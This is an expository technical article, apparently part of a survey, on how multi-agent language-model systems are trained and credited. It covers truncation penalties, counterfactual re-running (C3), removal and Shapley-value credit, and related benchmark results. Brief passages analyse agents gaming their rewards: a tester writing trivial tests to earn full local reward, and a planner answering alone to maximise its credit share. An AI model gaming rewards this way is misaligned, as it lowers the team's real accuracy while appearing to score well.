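During reinforcement learning, the trainer has to decide what reward to give solutions that are cut off at the token limit. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, warns that the usual penalty can punish sound reasoning just for being long, and that this noise can seriously disrupt training. One remedy it offers, overlong filtering, leaves cut-off solutions out of the training update. Another, soft overlong punishment, deducts an amount from the reward that grows as a solution nears the limit.

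*ReSPO* (2026) specifies a version of the soft penalty. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, minus a penalty that is zero up to 4,096 tokens and rises steadily to 1 at the 8,192-token limit. A right answer of 6,144 tokens therefore earns 0.5, and one that just fits within the limit earns zero, which is still better than a short wrong answer. Unlike under the strict completeness rule, a wrong answer never scores above a right one. But a solution that is cut off before it gives its answer counts as wrong and earns −2, however good its reasoning was.

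*VL Norm* (2025) tested both remedies with a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle, and found that neither helped. Filtering led to the longest responses, probably because overrunning was no longer penalized. The soft penalty led to the shortest, which limited the model's exploration and performance.

*EasyPPO* (2026) found a more serious problem with filtering in PPO, a method that trains two models together. The actor writes the solutions and the critic predicts their reward. When the trainer removed cut-off solutions from both models' updates, the reward for finished solutions rose, but eventually almost every solution hit the length limit and overall reward stayed low. Filtering both models' updates rewards correctness among finished solutions but doesn't directly reward finishing. By that standard, a model that finishes 10% of its solutions and gets 90% of those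 right scores higher than one that finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, although the first solves 9% of problems and the second 54%. The paper proposes filtering only the actor's updates, so that the critic still learns that running over the limit lowers the reward.

An evaluator who averages an agent's scores over only its complete messages makes the same mistake. The average should also include truncated messages, scored by their effect on the rest of the chain.

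### Interrupting a run to ask for its answer

Stopping an agent early can also be useful if the evaluator asks it for a conclusion. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) did this with seven agents that answer hard questions by searching a document collection many times. At each turn, they copied the run so far and asked the copy for an answer, while the original continued unaffected. The copy could reply that it had no candidate answer yet. Comparing these early answers with the reference answer showed how accuracy changed from turn to turn.

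Four of the seven agents came close to their final accuracy after several turns and gained little from later turns. A fifth also came close early, but tended to stop once it had the right answer. The other two, GLM-4.7 and Tongyi-DR, kept improving gradually. In one run, an agent answered after 23 turns although the answer had been available since the eighth.

Soudani and colleagues then added a controller that could let an agent continue, stop it and request an answer, or give it a new line of search. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 10 points for six of the seven agents and fell by 0.8 points for the other. Tongyi-DR gained the most, rising from 37.9% to 47.9% while its searches fell from 78 to 34 per question. Stopping early is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because Tongyi-DR was one of the two agents that had kept improving. The controller's new search queries, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5,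 probably helped.

Early answers measure how well a run would do if it ended now, which can differ from its value $V$ if it continues. A search that finds the first of two necessary documents may make the final answer possible without changing the early one. A flat stretch in the accuracy curve therefore doesn't prove that the turns in it were useless. The evidence of waste is stronger when accuracy stays flat to the end of the run, as it nearly did for the four agents that levelled off early.

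## What does re-running the rest of the chain show about one message?

Interrupting an agent and asking for its answer shows how far the run has got, but not how it would end. Re-running the rest of the chain several times from that point can estimate how it would end. Doing the same from other messages the agent might have written shows whether this one was better or worse than usual.

Chen, Sun and colleagues built a training method, C3, on this idea. They described it in a paper posted in March 2026, *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration*, and by October had revised the paper and retitled it *The Trace Is the State*.

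### How C3 scores a message

C3 holds the chain's models fixed while it scores the messages at one decision point:

1. The chain runs once, and the system records every message and tool result.
2. The system restores the record up to the point just before the chosen agent writes.
3. That agent writes $n$ alternative messages from the same context.
4. From each alternative, the remaining agents finish the task $c$ times, and a program checks the final answers.
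5. Each alternative's score is its own average reward minus the average reward of the others.

In symbols, with $\bar R_j$ for the average reward of alternative $j$, the estimated advantage is

$$\hat A_j = \bar R_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \bar R_k$$

A task's difficulty raises or lowers all the rewards together, and subtracting the average reward of the other alternatives removes this shared effect. If the average included alternative $j$, every score would be multiplied by $(n-1)/n$.

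Suppose the delivery firm's planner, which writes plans A and B equally often, happens to write each of them twice. The chain with the careful checker then finishes four times from each copy:

| Alternative | Right answers out of 4 | Average reward | Average of the other three | C3's score | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, first copy | 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Plan A, second copy | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 | −0.17 |
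| Plan B, first copy | 3 | 0.75 | 0.58 | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| Plan B, second copy | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.17 |

All four scores have the right sign, but one copy of each plan gets three times the score of the other, purely by luck.

Chen and colleagues prove that the score is unbiased. If the evaluator repeated the whole procedure many times, drawing new competitors each time, a plan's average score would equal its true advantage. The proof requires that the alternatives and continuations are independent, and that the number of continuations doesn't depend on the results so far. It also requires that the record holds everything that later agents and tools depend on, a condition the paper calls "the trace is the state".

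### How noisy the scores are

An unbiased score can still be far off in any one case. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the reward from a single continuation, and $B = nc$ the total number of continuations at the decision point. Chen and colleagues derive the variance of a score as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{c} + \frac{\sigma^2}{(n-1)\,c} = \frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)}$$

The message's own continuations contribute $\sigma^2/c$ to the variance of its score, and its competitors' continuations contribute the rest. With 4 alternatives and 4 continuations each, $B$ is 16 and the variance is $16\sigma^2/48 = \sigma^2/3$. For the firm's two plans, $\sigma^2$ averages about 0.20, so a score has a standard deviation of about 0.26, while the true advantages are only 0.17 above or below zero.

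This formula doesn't account for chance in which alternatives the agent writes. With unlimited continuations, the scores in the firm's example would be −0.23 and +0.23 rather than −0.17 and +0.17, because two of each plan's three competitors are copies of the other plan.

With 16 continuations in total, a score's variance is $0.25\sigma^2$ for two alternatives, $0.33\sigma^2$ for four and $0.57\sigma^2$ for eight. Two alternatives give the least noisy scores but allow only one comparison, whereas four allow six, so the formula alone doesn't determine how many alternatives to draw.

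The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula either. A longer chain makes the scores noisier if it increases $\sigma^2$, or if the developer has to spread the same budget over more messages. Chen and colleagues checked the formula on six layouts with 2 to 10 messages per run, and the measured variance was always between 0.90 and 1.07 times the prediction. Their rewards came from comparing answers with a reference. If a judge graded the final answers instead, its inconsistency would add to $\sigma^2$.

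### Early messages in longer chains

Scores are useful for ranking only if the alternatives differ by more than the noise. Chen and colleagues tested this on the opening message of each layout, using four alternative messages and four continuations from each. They split each alternative's continuations into two pairs and ranked the alternatives once with each pair. Split-half reliability is the average correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

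They also estimated $S$, the variance of the alternatives' true values, and $N$, the noise variance of an average over four continuations. Each half has only two continuations and so twice the noise, which gives a predicted reliability of

$$\frac{S}{S + 2N}$$

| Layout | Measured reliability | $S$ | $N$ | Predicted reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-agent chain | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.63 |
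| 3-agent chain | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| 2 agents alternating, 4 messages | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.49 |
| Planner, 2 parallel solvers, integrator | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.27 |
| 5-agent chain | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 10-agent chain | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.03 |

Reliability falls mainly because the alternatives become more alike. From the 2-agent to the 10-agent chain, $N$ roughly doubles, while $S$ shrinks to about a twenty-fifth of its size. The predicted reliability would have dropped from 0.63 to 0.44 if only the noise had changed, and to 0.06 if only the differences between alternatives had changed.

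More continuations could in principle make up for this. With four continuations per alternative, the 10-agent chain has an $N$ of 0.049, so $\sigma^2$ is about 0.196. Matching the 2-agent chain's ratio of $N$ to $S$ would require an $N$ of about 0.0009, or about 220 continuations per alternative. Because $S$ is reported as 0.003, it could be anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.0035 before rounding, which gives a range of about 190 to 260 continuations. Sampling error is probably larger than this rounding error, because $S$ is a small difference between two measured variances. At 220 continuations per alternative, scoring one decision with four alternatives would mean running the nine later agents 880 times, for a total of 7,920 messages.

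It would seldom be worth the compute. An $S$ of 0.003 means that the chances of success after different opening messages typically vary by only 5 percentage points, compared with 28 in the 2-agent chain. The first agent in the 10-agent chain, the Reader, only restates the problem, and the later agents can also read the original question. In the 2-agent chain, the first agent plans the solution and the second has to turn that plan into an answer. Reliability is low largely because the Reader's wording has little effect on whether the 10-agent chain succeeds.

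Reliability therefore depends on more than length. When two agents alternate, each run has four messages, but reliability is 0.46, well above the 3-agent chain's 0.16. Chen and colleagues measured only opening messages, so the table doesn't show whether a message near the end of a long chain, with few agents left to repair or replace it, is easier to score.

The reliability figures also cover only problems on which the message seemed to matter. Chen and colleagues left out any problem where a pair of continuations gave all the alternatives the same reward, because there was no ranking to compare. This removed 35% of problems for the 2-agent chain when they used 4 alternatives, and 50% for the 3-agent chain when they used 3.

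### Continuations against a trained critic

A critic, which predicts the reward from the text, can score a new message without running the chain. If it only estimates $V$, it gives every alternative the same number, so it can't rank them. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a critic to estimate $Q$ for each alternative. They trained it on data from 400 decision points in the 2-agent chain, with four alternatives at each point and four continuations from each alternative.

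They tested it on 100 other decision points. To build a reference ranking, they ran 16 fresh continuations from every alternative and ranked the alternatives by average reward. The critic's rankings correlated with the reference at 0.29, and C3's rankings, from its own four continuations, correlated at 0.69. Rankings from a second set of 16 continuations correlated with the first at 0.73. These figures cover slightly different problems, but on the 75 where every method produced a ranking, C3 still came close, at 0.70 compared with 0.76 between the two sets of 16.

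Even 16 re-runs don't give a definitive ranking. For this reason, *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026), which scores a single agent's steps in a simulated household, compares independent sets of re-runs. It uses agreement between the sets to measure reproducibility and doesn't treat either set as the truth.

The critic's poor results don't rule out prediction in general. The critic was a small model that read at most 1,024 tokens, although training it on two and four times as much data did not close the gap. A strong language model used as a judge, as in MASPO, might predict the continuations better, but Chen and colleagues did not test one. They also made the comparison only on the 2-agent chain, where the alternatives differ most. On longer chains, four continuations would give a much poorer ranking.

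### Training with C3

Chen and colleagues then used C3's scores to train a chain of two agents, both running on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The Reasoner plans a solution and the Actor gives the final answer. They compared C3 with two established methods:

- **MAPPO** trains a central critic to predict the expected reward at each decision point, using the contexts of all the agents.
- **MAGRPO** runs the whole chain several times, compares each run's reward with the group's average, and gives the resulting score to every message in the run.

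Each method could use eight final answers per problem. MAPPO and MAGRPO ran the chain eight times from the start, which takes 16 messages. C3 sampled two plans and four answers for each plan, which takes 10 messages. The four answers to a plan serve as continuations when C3 scores the plan and as alternatives when it scores the Actor. The Actor's score has no continuation noise because its message determines the reward.

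The main experiment limited every message to 512 tokens and trained five models with each method. A second experiment allowed 2,048 tokens and trained one model with each method.

| Percentage of right answers | Untrained | MAPPO | MAGRPO | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 512 tokens | not reported | 69.3 | 74.5 | 82.8 |
| MATH500, 2,048 tokens | 88.5 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| Average of four benchmarks, 2,048 tokens | 63.0 | 64.2 | 64.0 | 65.3 |

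Under the 512-token limit, C3 led MAGRPO by 8.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 9.1) on MATH500, the set of 500 competition problems used in several experiments described earlier. It led by less than 0.3 points on two easier sets of school problems, and its 2.7-point lead on a harder 30-problem exam could be due to chance.

With 2,048 tokens, C3 gained 2.26 points over the untrained model on average, compared with 1.17 for MAPPO. About two thirds of C3's lead over MAPPO came from one benchmark, AMC23. Each method was trained only once, so it is unknown how much these results would vary between training runs. C3 used fewer training tokens than MAPPO, 120 million compared with 192 million.

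The MAGRPO scores for the 2,048-token limit come from partway through its training. Later in training, its replies ran up to that limit and its MATH500 score collapsed to 1.9%.

On the project page they published in March, Chen and colleagues report testing C3 without its central step, the comparison of alternatives from the same restored context. Accuracy fell from 90.7% to 86.5%. The page gives the same MATH500 scores as the revised paper, so this test probably also used the 512-token limit. The result supports comparing messages in the same context, but doesn't show whether the benefit would remain with a higher token limit.

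### How much of the gain comes from fitting the limit?

With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained chain scores 88.5% on MATH500, higher than any of the trained chains with 512. Many of the failures under the shorter limit may therefore be solutions that were cut off before they finished. C3 could have gained its 8.3 points largely by training the agents to finish within the limit. When all the methods had a higher limit, its lead over MAGRPO on the same problems shrank to half a point.

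The paper's appendices don't settle this, because they report neither how many replies hit the limit nor how the untrained chain scores with 512 tokens. The two experiments also differ in training data, amount of training and method of sampling answers, and the chain had less room to improve with 2,048 tokens. Less training and scores already near the maximum would lead to smaller gains even if reply length had no effect.

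But the appendices show that the methods treat long messages differently. MAPPO divides each message's advantage by its length, so a long failed message gets the same total penalty as a short one. C3 applies the full advantage to every token, so a failed message of 512 tokens has four times the weight of one with 128. C3's training therefore discourages failures that run to the length limit more strongly. This may explain part of C3's lead over MAPPO, and it is unrelated to whether re-running the chain gives better estimates.

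Much of the gap under the short limit is therefore probably due to length. Fitting a limit is still useful in a chain that has one, and C3 rewards it because a cut-off answer gets no reward. Testing the models trained with 512 tokens at 2,048 could show whether C3 also taught better reasoning.

### When the record leaves something out

C3's scores can be wrong even with unlimited continuations if the record is incomplete. Suppose the firm's checker keeps a notebook of every figure it reads, and the record doesn't include the notebook. During a re-run with plan A, the checker could then find the number of trips in notes left over from a re-run with plan B. Plan A would seem much better than it is, and more continuations would repeat the error. Split-half reliability wouldn't reveal the problem, since both halves could use the same leftover notes.

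Outside information can also change between runs. If the solver looks up the fuel price on a website and the price rises from 1.50 to 1.60 euros a litre, the same correct plan leads to 153.60 euros instead of 144, and the program marks the answer wrong. If the price rises after plan A's continuations but before plan B's, the change lowers only plan B's score. Running the alternatives side by side would avoid this bias, though all of them would still be marked wrong after the price change.

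A tool that changes something is harder to handle. If one continuation deletes a file or places an order, the next continuation starts from a different state unless the system undoes the change.

Chen and colleagues advise developers to record the inputs, outputs, versions and side effects of every tool call, along with agents' memory and any decision about which agent acts next. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which re-runs failed multi-agent systems to test possible fixes, similarly requires that the system behave the same way whenever it receives the recorded results, and that outside data be reset, isolated or restored. *AgentRewind* (2026) puts this into practice for single agents by saving checkpoints of the agent's context and environment so that it can restore them together.

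### Why old continuations can't stand in for new ones

Re-running the remaining agents is expensive, so an evaluator might want to reuse their original outputs instead. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, tested a version of this shortcut with single agents that fix software bugs. Some methods for choosing between models assume that a run's logged results still show what would happen if a different model took over partway through. Gonuguntla stopped runs after 30% or 70% of their steps, rebuilt the environment and let either the same model or a different one continue.

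The table gives the share of the original run's remaining actions that came before the new run first departed from it.

| Continuation | From 30% of the run | From 70% of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, then the same model | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Small model, then a larger one | 3.2% | 34.4% |
| Larger model, then the same model | 73.8% | 85.8% |
| Larger model, then a small one | 8.0% | 39.4% |

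After an early change of model, more than 90% of the logged actions no longer applied to the new run. Predicting the results from the new model's own logged run on the same bug also failed, missing all three successes and predicting two that didn't occur. These are only five cases, because the agents solved at most 3% of the bugs, but their actions clearly diverged from the logged ones.

Replacing a planner's message changes what the solver reads, much as changing the model early in the chain does, so the solver's old reply can't show what the new plan would have led to. C3 avoids this problem by generating every continuation afresh.

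Gonuguntla rebuilt the outside environment by running the recorded commands again, and 99.99% of 11,702 commands returned the same code as before. Chen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that restoring text doesn't restore an outside environment, which may well be true, but the study didn't test it.

The models ran at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from their choice of words. Even so, in the rows where the same model continues, the small model departed from its own earlier run more than 90% of the time. An evaluator who runs one continuation at temperature zero and treats it as the only possible result can be badly misled.

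### Restoring the text doesn't restore the exact computation

These differences arise because computers round numbers. A language model's calculations involve long sums, and the order of addition, which affects the rounding, depends on what else the hardware is processing. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then changes too.

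C3 restores a run by having the model reread the recorded text. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how much rereading differs from resuming the model's saved internal state. The tests used single models on grade-school math problems, at points where the model had nearly chosen a different token. Matteson estimated how much each choice helped or hurt the final answer, then recorded whether the estimate was positive, negative or zero.

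Two identical sets of continuations from the saved state disagreed on 9% to 23% of the estimates. Reading the text again raised the disagreement by 14 to 28 percentage points. Most changes were to or from zero, and few estimates switched between positive and negative. All the disagreement disappeared when Matteson used software that runs the calculations in a fixed order.

The average error was consistent with zero, so the errors matter little to C3, which averages over many messages in training, but they matter more when looking for the few decisive choices in a run. When Matteson selected choices with large estimated effects, the selections from re-read text overlapped with those from the saved state by 34% to 90%, while two selections from the saved state overlapped by 63% to 96%. Whole messages usually differ more than single tokens do, so rounding may be less of a problem for C3, but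 Matteson didn't test messages.

Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, isn't enough to reproduce a run either. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) describes a multi-agent run that stopped because of a connection error. When the researchers ran it again with the same seeds, even the part before the failure came out differently, so they kept the whole second run instead of attaching its ending to the first. An evaluator scoring a message should restore the recorded text of the earlier messages, since regenerating them could change the context.

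### Turning continuations into labels

MALT (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an earlier training method, also runs the chain several times from each message, but reduces the results to labels. It uses three agents: a generator that answers the question, a verifier that criticises the answer, and a refiner that writes the final version. For each question, the generator writes three answers, the verifier writes three critiques of each answer, and the refiner writes three final versions for each critique, which makes 27 final answers. A critique's value is the share of its three final versions that are right, and a generator's answer gets the average value of its three critiques.

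Messages with a value above 0.5 count as good and the rest as bad. All three agents learn to imitate good messages. The verifier and refiner also learn from pairs of one good and one bad message written in response to the same input.

The cut-off discards information that C3 would keep. A critique that leads to a right answer every time gets the same label as one that does so two times out of three, so MALT never ranks the first above the second. The cut-off can also create a preference by luck. If two critiques each have a 50% chance of leading to a right answer, labels based on three continuations each will differ half the time.

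MALT also gathers all its labels before training begins. A generator's answer may get a good label because the untrained refiner could use it, and that label stays the same after the refiner changes. C3 measures the messages again with the current models in every training round.

MALT's gains with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, depended on voting. With a majority vote over three runs, the trained chain scored 57.3% on competition mathematics, 90.5% on grade-school mathematics and 81.5% on common-sense questions, which was 2.5 to 3.8 points above the untrained chain with the same voting. Without voting, training raised the competition mathematics score by 0.5 points, lowered the grade-school score by 1.3 points and left the common-sense score unchanged. A smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, improved without voting, from 60.5% to 71.0% on grade-school mathematics.

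### Scoring alternatives without running the rest

AT-GRPO keeps C3's comparison of messages from the same context but drops the continuations. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, have each agent write four candidates at every turn and score them immediately. Only the best candidate goes on to the next agent. Each score adds a team reward to a reward for the agent's own job:

$$r_i = \alpha\, r_{\text{team}} + r_i^{\text{local}}$$

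They set $\alpha$ to 1. In programming, the team reward is the share of trusted tests that the current program passes. The coder's own reward is also its program's pass rate, while the tester's is the share of its new tests that a known correct program passes.

The table gives results for AT-GRPO and ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-8B, with one model playing all the roles. Ordinary GRPO compares messages from different runs even when the agents had read different things.

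| Benchmark | Untrained agents | GRPO | AT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) | 16.0% | 30.0% | 96.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 17.6% | 10.3% | 18.1% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 56.5% | 53.2% | 56.8% |

GRPO made the agents worse on the last two benchmarks, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the mismatched comparisons. AT-GRPO didn't make the agents worse there, but it hardly improved on the untrained agents. Its large gain was in Sokoban, where a program can check the position after every turn.

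An immediate score works less well when a message's benefit appears later. A tester can earn its full local reward by writing tests that any program passes, even though they would never help the coder find a mistake. The team reward doesn't distinguish those tests from harder ones either, because the coder hasn't yet revised the program in response. If the delivery firm scored plans by immediately checking their statements, it would send only plan A to the solver, so the training data would contain no run in which the careful checker repaired plan B.

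## How else can the final result be turned into a score for each agent?

C3 compares a message with others that the same agent might have written. A simpler method compares the run with one in which the agent writes nothing. Other methods compare every possible team, trace the final answer back through one recorded run, or train a model to predict which outputs lead to good results.

### Removing one agent

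Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, train a chain of two agents. A Thinker reads a mathematics problem and writes some reasoning, then a Solver reads both and gives the answer. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer without the Thinker's message. The Thinker's credit is the difference between the two results:

$$\Delta_{\text{Thinker}} = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}$$

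If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the Thinker's credit is 1 when only the joint run is right, −1 when only the solo run is right, and 0 when the results match. A shared reward rewards the Thinker for every right answer, even if the Solver would have found it alone. Li and colleagues report that in some pairings the Solver did better without the Thinker. The chain gives no answer without a Solver, so CCPO scores the Solver by combining the joint and solo results instead.

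One pair of runs is a noisy measure. If the Solver is right half the time no matter what it reads, a useless Thinker still gets a credit of 1 in a quarter of cases and −1 in another quarter.

On MATH500, CCPO beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 points with all four base models. In the 18 comparisons that used GRPO for training, it raised accuracy in 13 and lowered it in 5. With GSPO, a related training method, it raised accuracy in 7 comparisons, lowered it in 5 and left it unchanged in 3. The largest gain, 15 points, and the largest loss, 12.5 points, came from different models on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The results come from single training runs, and a score on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so the MATH500 gains are persuasive mainly because all four models improved.

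It is also unclear which part of CCPO produces the gains. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result leaves the Thinker's average training update unchanged, because that result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. The subtraction can help only by making the updates less noisy, and GRPO already reduces the same noise by subtracting the average reward for each problem. The Solver's combined reward may therefore contribute more to the gains than the Thinker's credit does.

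The same paper tests SEPO, a method that needs less computation, in which the two agents rate themselves and each other. A program still checks the final answer and gives both agents a reward of 1 or −1. The ratings shift that reward slightly, so the agent with the higher rating gets a larger reward for a right answer and a larger penalty for a wrong one. SEPO beat the shared reward in 6 of 15 comparisons, lost 3 and tied 6.

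### The value of being present

As the delivery firm's example showed, a removal score combines the advantage of a message with the value of having the agent there at all. With $\varnothing$ for a blank message,

$$Q(h,a) - Q(h,\varnothing) = A(h,a) + \big[V(h) - Q(h,\varnothing)\big]$$

The left side is the removal score. The term in brackets is the value of the agent's presence, which varies by agent and is 0.58 for the firm's planner.

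This can distort comparisons between agents. Without the careful checker, the firm would have to use the solver's answer, which is right 30% of the time on average. The checker's average removal score is therefore 0.63 − 0.30 = 0.33. When the planner writes plan A, the worse of its two plans, its expected removal score is still higher, at 0.41.

When removal is used to estimate a message's advantage, Chen and colleagues call the term in brackets its bias. More runs won't reduce this bias, because it is not noise. Removing a message gives the later agents an input they would almost never see in a normal run, and they may respond in unusual ways.

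Chen and colleagues measured this bias for the first agent of their three-agent chain on 150 mathematics problems. They averaged the result over four of the agent's messages, each continued four times, and compared that average with the result after a blank message. A fixed placeholder gave much the same results as a blank.

| Problems | Number | Average bias | Middle half of the values | Exactly zero |
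|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message influences the answer, and its alternatives differ in value | 52 | +0.02 | −0.08 to +0.19 | 3 |
| Message influences the answer, but its alternatives have equal value | 23 | −0.01 | all 0 | 22 |

The other 75 problems were those where the message influenced the final answer less. Over all 150, the average absolute bias was about 0.16. Some of that is chance, because the noise in this chain alone could produce an average difference of up to about 0.17 if each blank-message result came from four runs. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how large the bias is on individual problems. On the 52 problems where it should matter most, the positive and negative values nearly cancelled out, so the first agent's presence was worth little on average.

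### Dividing the result among three agents

Removal also gives misleading scores when two agents do the same job. Suppose the delivery firm replaces its planner and checker with two readers, A and B, that both have the trip log and can each pass the figures to the solver. Without the solver, the readers work out the cost themselves and are right 30% of the time. The solver has to guess if both readers are missing.

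| Agents taking part | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Reader A, reader B, or both | 0.30 |
| Solver alone | 0.12 |
| Solver with reader A, reader B, or both | 0.90 |

Removing either reader alone changes nothing, so both get a removal score of zero. But an engineer who deleted every agent with a score of zero would remove both readers, which lowers accuracy from 0.90 to 0.12.

The Shapley value avoids this because it also counts what an agent adds to smaller groups. Suppose the agents join the team one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of agent $i$ is what it adds on average:

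$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(v(B_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(B_\pi)\Big)$$

Here $\pi$ runs through all $n!$ orders in which the $n$ agents could join, $B_\pi$ is the group that joined before agent $i$, and $v$ is the accuracy of a group. With three agents there are six orders:

| Order of joining | Reader A adds | Reader B adds | Solver adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, solver | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
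| A, solver, B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B, A, solver | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B, solver, A | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Solver, A, B | 0.78 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Solver, B, A | 0 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The three shares add up to the team's accuracy of 0.90. The removal scores are 0, 0 and 0.60, so a third of that accuracy is not credited to any agent.

But the Shapley value doesn't show that the firm could save money by dropping one reader. It also gives credit for duplicated work. In a team of only reader A and the solver, their shares would be 0.54 and 0.36. Adding reader B leaves accuracy at 0.90, but A's share falls to 0.23 and B also gets 0.23. Yang and colleagues, whose November 2025 framework uses Shapley values for training, write that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit. That is true when each agent is scored by removing it, but the Shapley value gives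 interchangeable agents equal shares.

### Fair shares as incentives

A fair division of the result can still encourage agents to make bad choices. Suppose a planner can either answer a question itself, and be right 40% of the time, or pass it to a specialist that is right 90% of the time without help. The planner's Shapley value is 0.40 if it answers and zero if it passes the question on. A planner that maximises its own share will answer the question itself, which lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points.

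Rules other than the Shapley value can also have this problem. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) studies rules that distribute the whole result, give nothing to contributors who add nothing under any option, and satisfy a condition of diminishing returns. It proves that in some situations every such rule gives a contributor the most credit for choosing the least valuable option. The paper is a mathematical study of credit for intellectual work and, despite its title, doesn't test agents that exaggerate their contribution.

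Without the diminishing-returns condition, the problem can be avoided. One solution divides the result equally among everyone who could have contributed under some option, so each contributor gains only when the total rises. But this is close to the shared reward that CCPO and similar methods try to improve on.

### What the division costs

Computing exact Shapley values requires the accuracy of every possible group of agents, while removing one agent at a time requires only the accuracy of the full team and of one smaller team for each agent.

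| Agents | Groups for exact Shapley values | Teams for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 31 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 11 |

These numbers are for one task, and the evaluator has to run each group several times if results vary. Sampling some of the joining orders at random requires fewer runs but adds noise to the scores.

Yang and colleagues propose testing smaller groups of agents by replaying the original messages up to the first turn of a removed agent. The remaining agents then write new messages, while the absent ones give a fixed default output. A judge divides each agent's share among its messages by marking whether each one contributed to the agent's overall effect, worked against it or was neutral. If an agent's share is negative, a message that worked against its overall effect receives a reward. Yang and colleagues use these shares only for successful runs. For failed runs,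 they look for the first error and train agents to prefer messages that repair it. They leave experiments to future work.

### SHARP: one removal for each worker

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a training method for systems in which a planner sends subtasks to workers that search the web or run code. One language model plays all the roles. A worker's reward is

$$0.9\,R + 0.9\,\big(R - R_{\text{without worker}}\big) + 0.1\,T$$

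where $R$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $T$ is a score for valid tool calls. Leaving tool calls aside, a worker earns 1.8 if the answer is right only because of its work, 0.9 if the answer would have been right anyway, and −0.9 if its work turned a right answer into a wrong one. The planner gets the shared reward too, and its extra credit depends on the average positive credit of its workers.

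SHARP calls the middle term a Shapley credit, but it is calculated by removing each worker once, not by averaging over groups. If two workers find the same necessary document, both get zero from that term, just as the firm's two readers would.

With Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks. The closest comparison is MATPO, which trains planners and workers with a shared reward and scored 30.81, so SHARP's relative gain over it is 5.7%. The paper's headline relative gains of 23.66% over single-agent methods and 14.05% over multi-agent ones are averages over several baselines, some of them untrained.

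On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, accuracy rose from 47.00% to 47.60% with extra credit for the planner alone, to 48.00% with extra credit for the workers alone, and to 50.76% with both. The test had only 200 questions, so the two smaller gains amount to one or two questions each. Removing every worker once nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained system used about 9% fewer tokens per question, which offsets some of the added computation.

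Even after training, removing a worker seldom changed the result. About 13% of worker calls turned a wrong answer into a right one and 4.4% did the reverse, compared with 11% and 5.5% before training. The other 83% got neither positive nor negative credit. Some of those workers were probably unnecessary, but others may have duplicated useful work or helped with a question that the planner still got wrong.

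In one of the paper's examples of a harmful worker, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties didn't exist yet, and the planner gave this as its answer. When SHARP hid the worker's report, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The worker was counted as harmful, so the reference answer must have matched that anachronism. A score based on the final result can therefore penalise a true message when the reference answer is wrong.

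### Tracing the answer through one run

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a method that scores agents without re-running the system. A language model takes each part of the final answer that earned points and traces it back through the recorded messages to the agents that introduced, changed or passed on the information. The method then works out which groups of agents were enough to support that part and divides that part's points among the agents using the Shapley formula.

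In the delivery firm's chain, the answer needs the solver and at least one reader. The formula gives two thirds of the credit to the solver and one sixth to each reader. These shares differ from those calculated earlier because a recorded run of the full team doesn't show how often the solver or a reader would have been right alone.

The method also depends on the language model to identify that either reader would have been enough. If it traces the figures only to reader A, then A and the solver each get half and B gets nothing. Jiang and colleagues list missed alternatives like this as one of the four recurring causes of large errors.

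The method was compared with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions. Three agents worked on separate parts of each question, and the system combined their answers.

| Method | Rank correlation with exact Shapley values | Average number of model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1 | 95.9 |
| Removal | 0.575 | 54.8 |
| A judge's overall rating | 0.479 | 13.7 |
| Tracing one recorded run | 0.814 | 13.7 |

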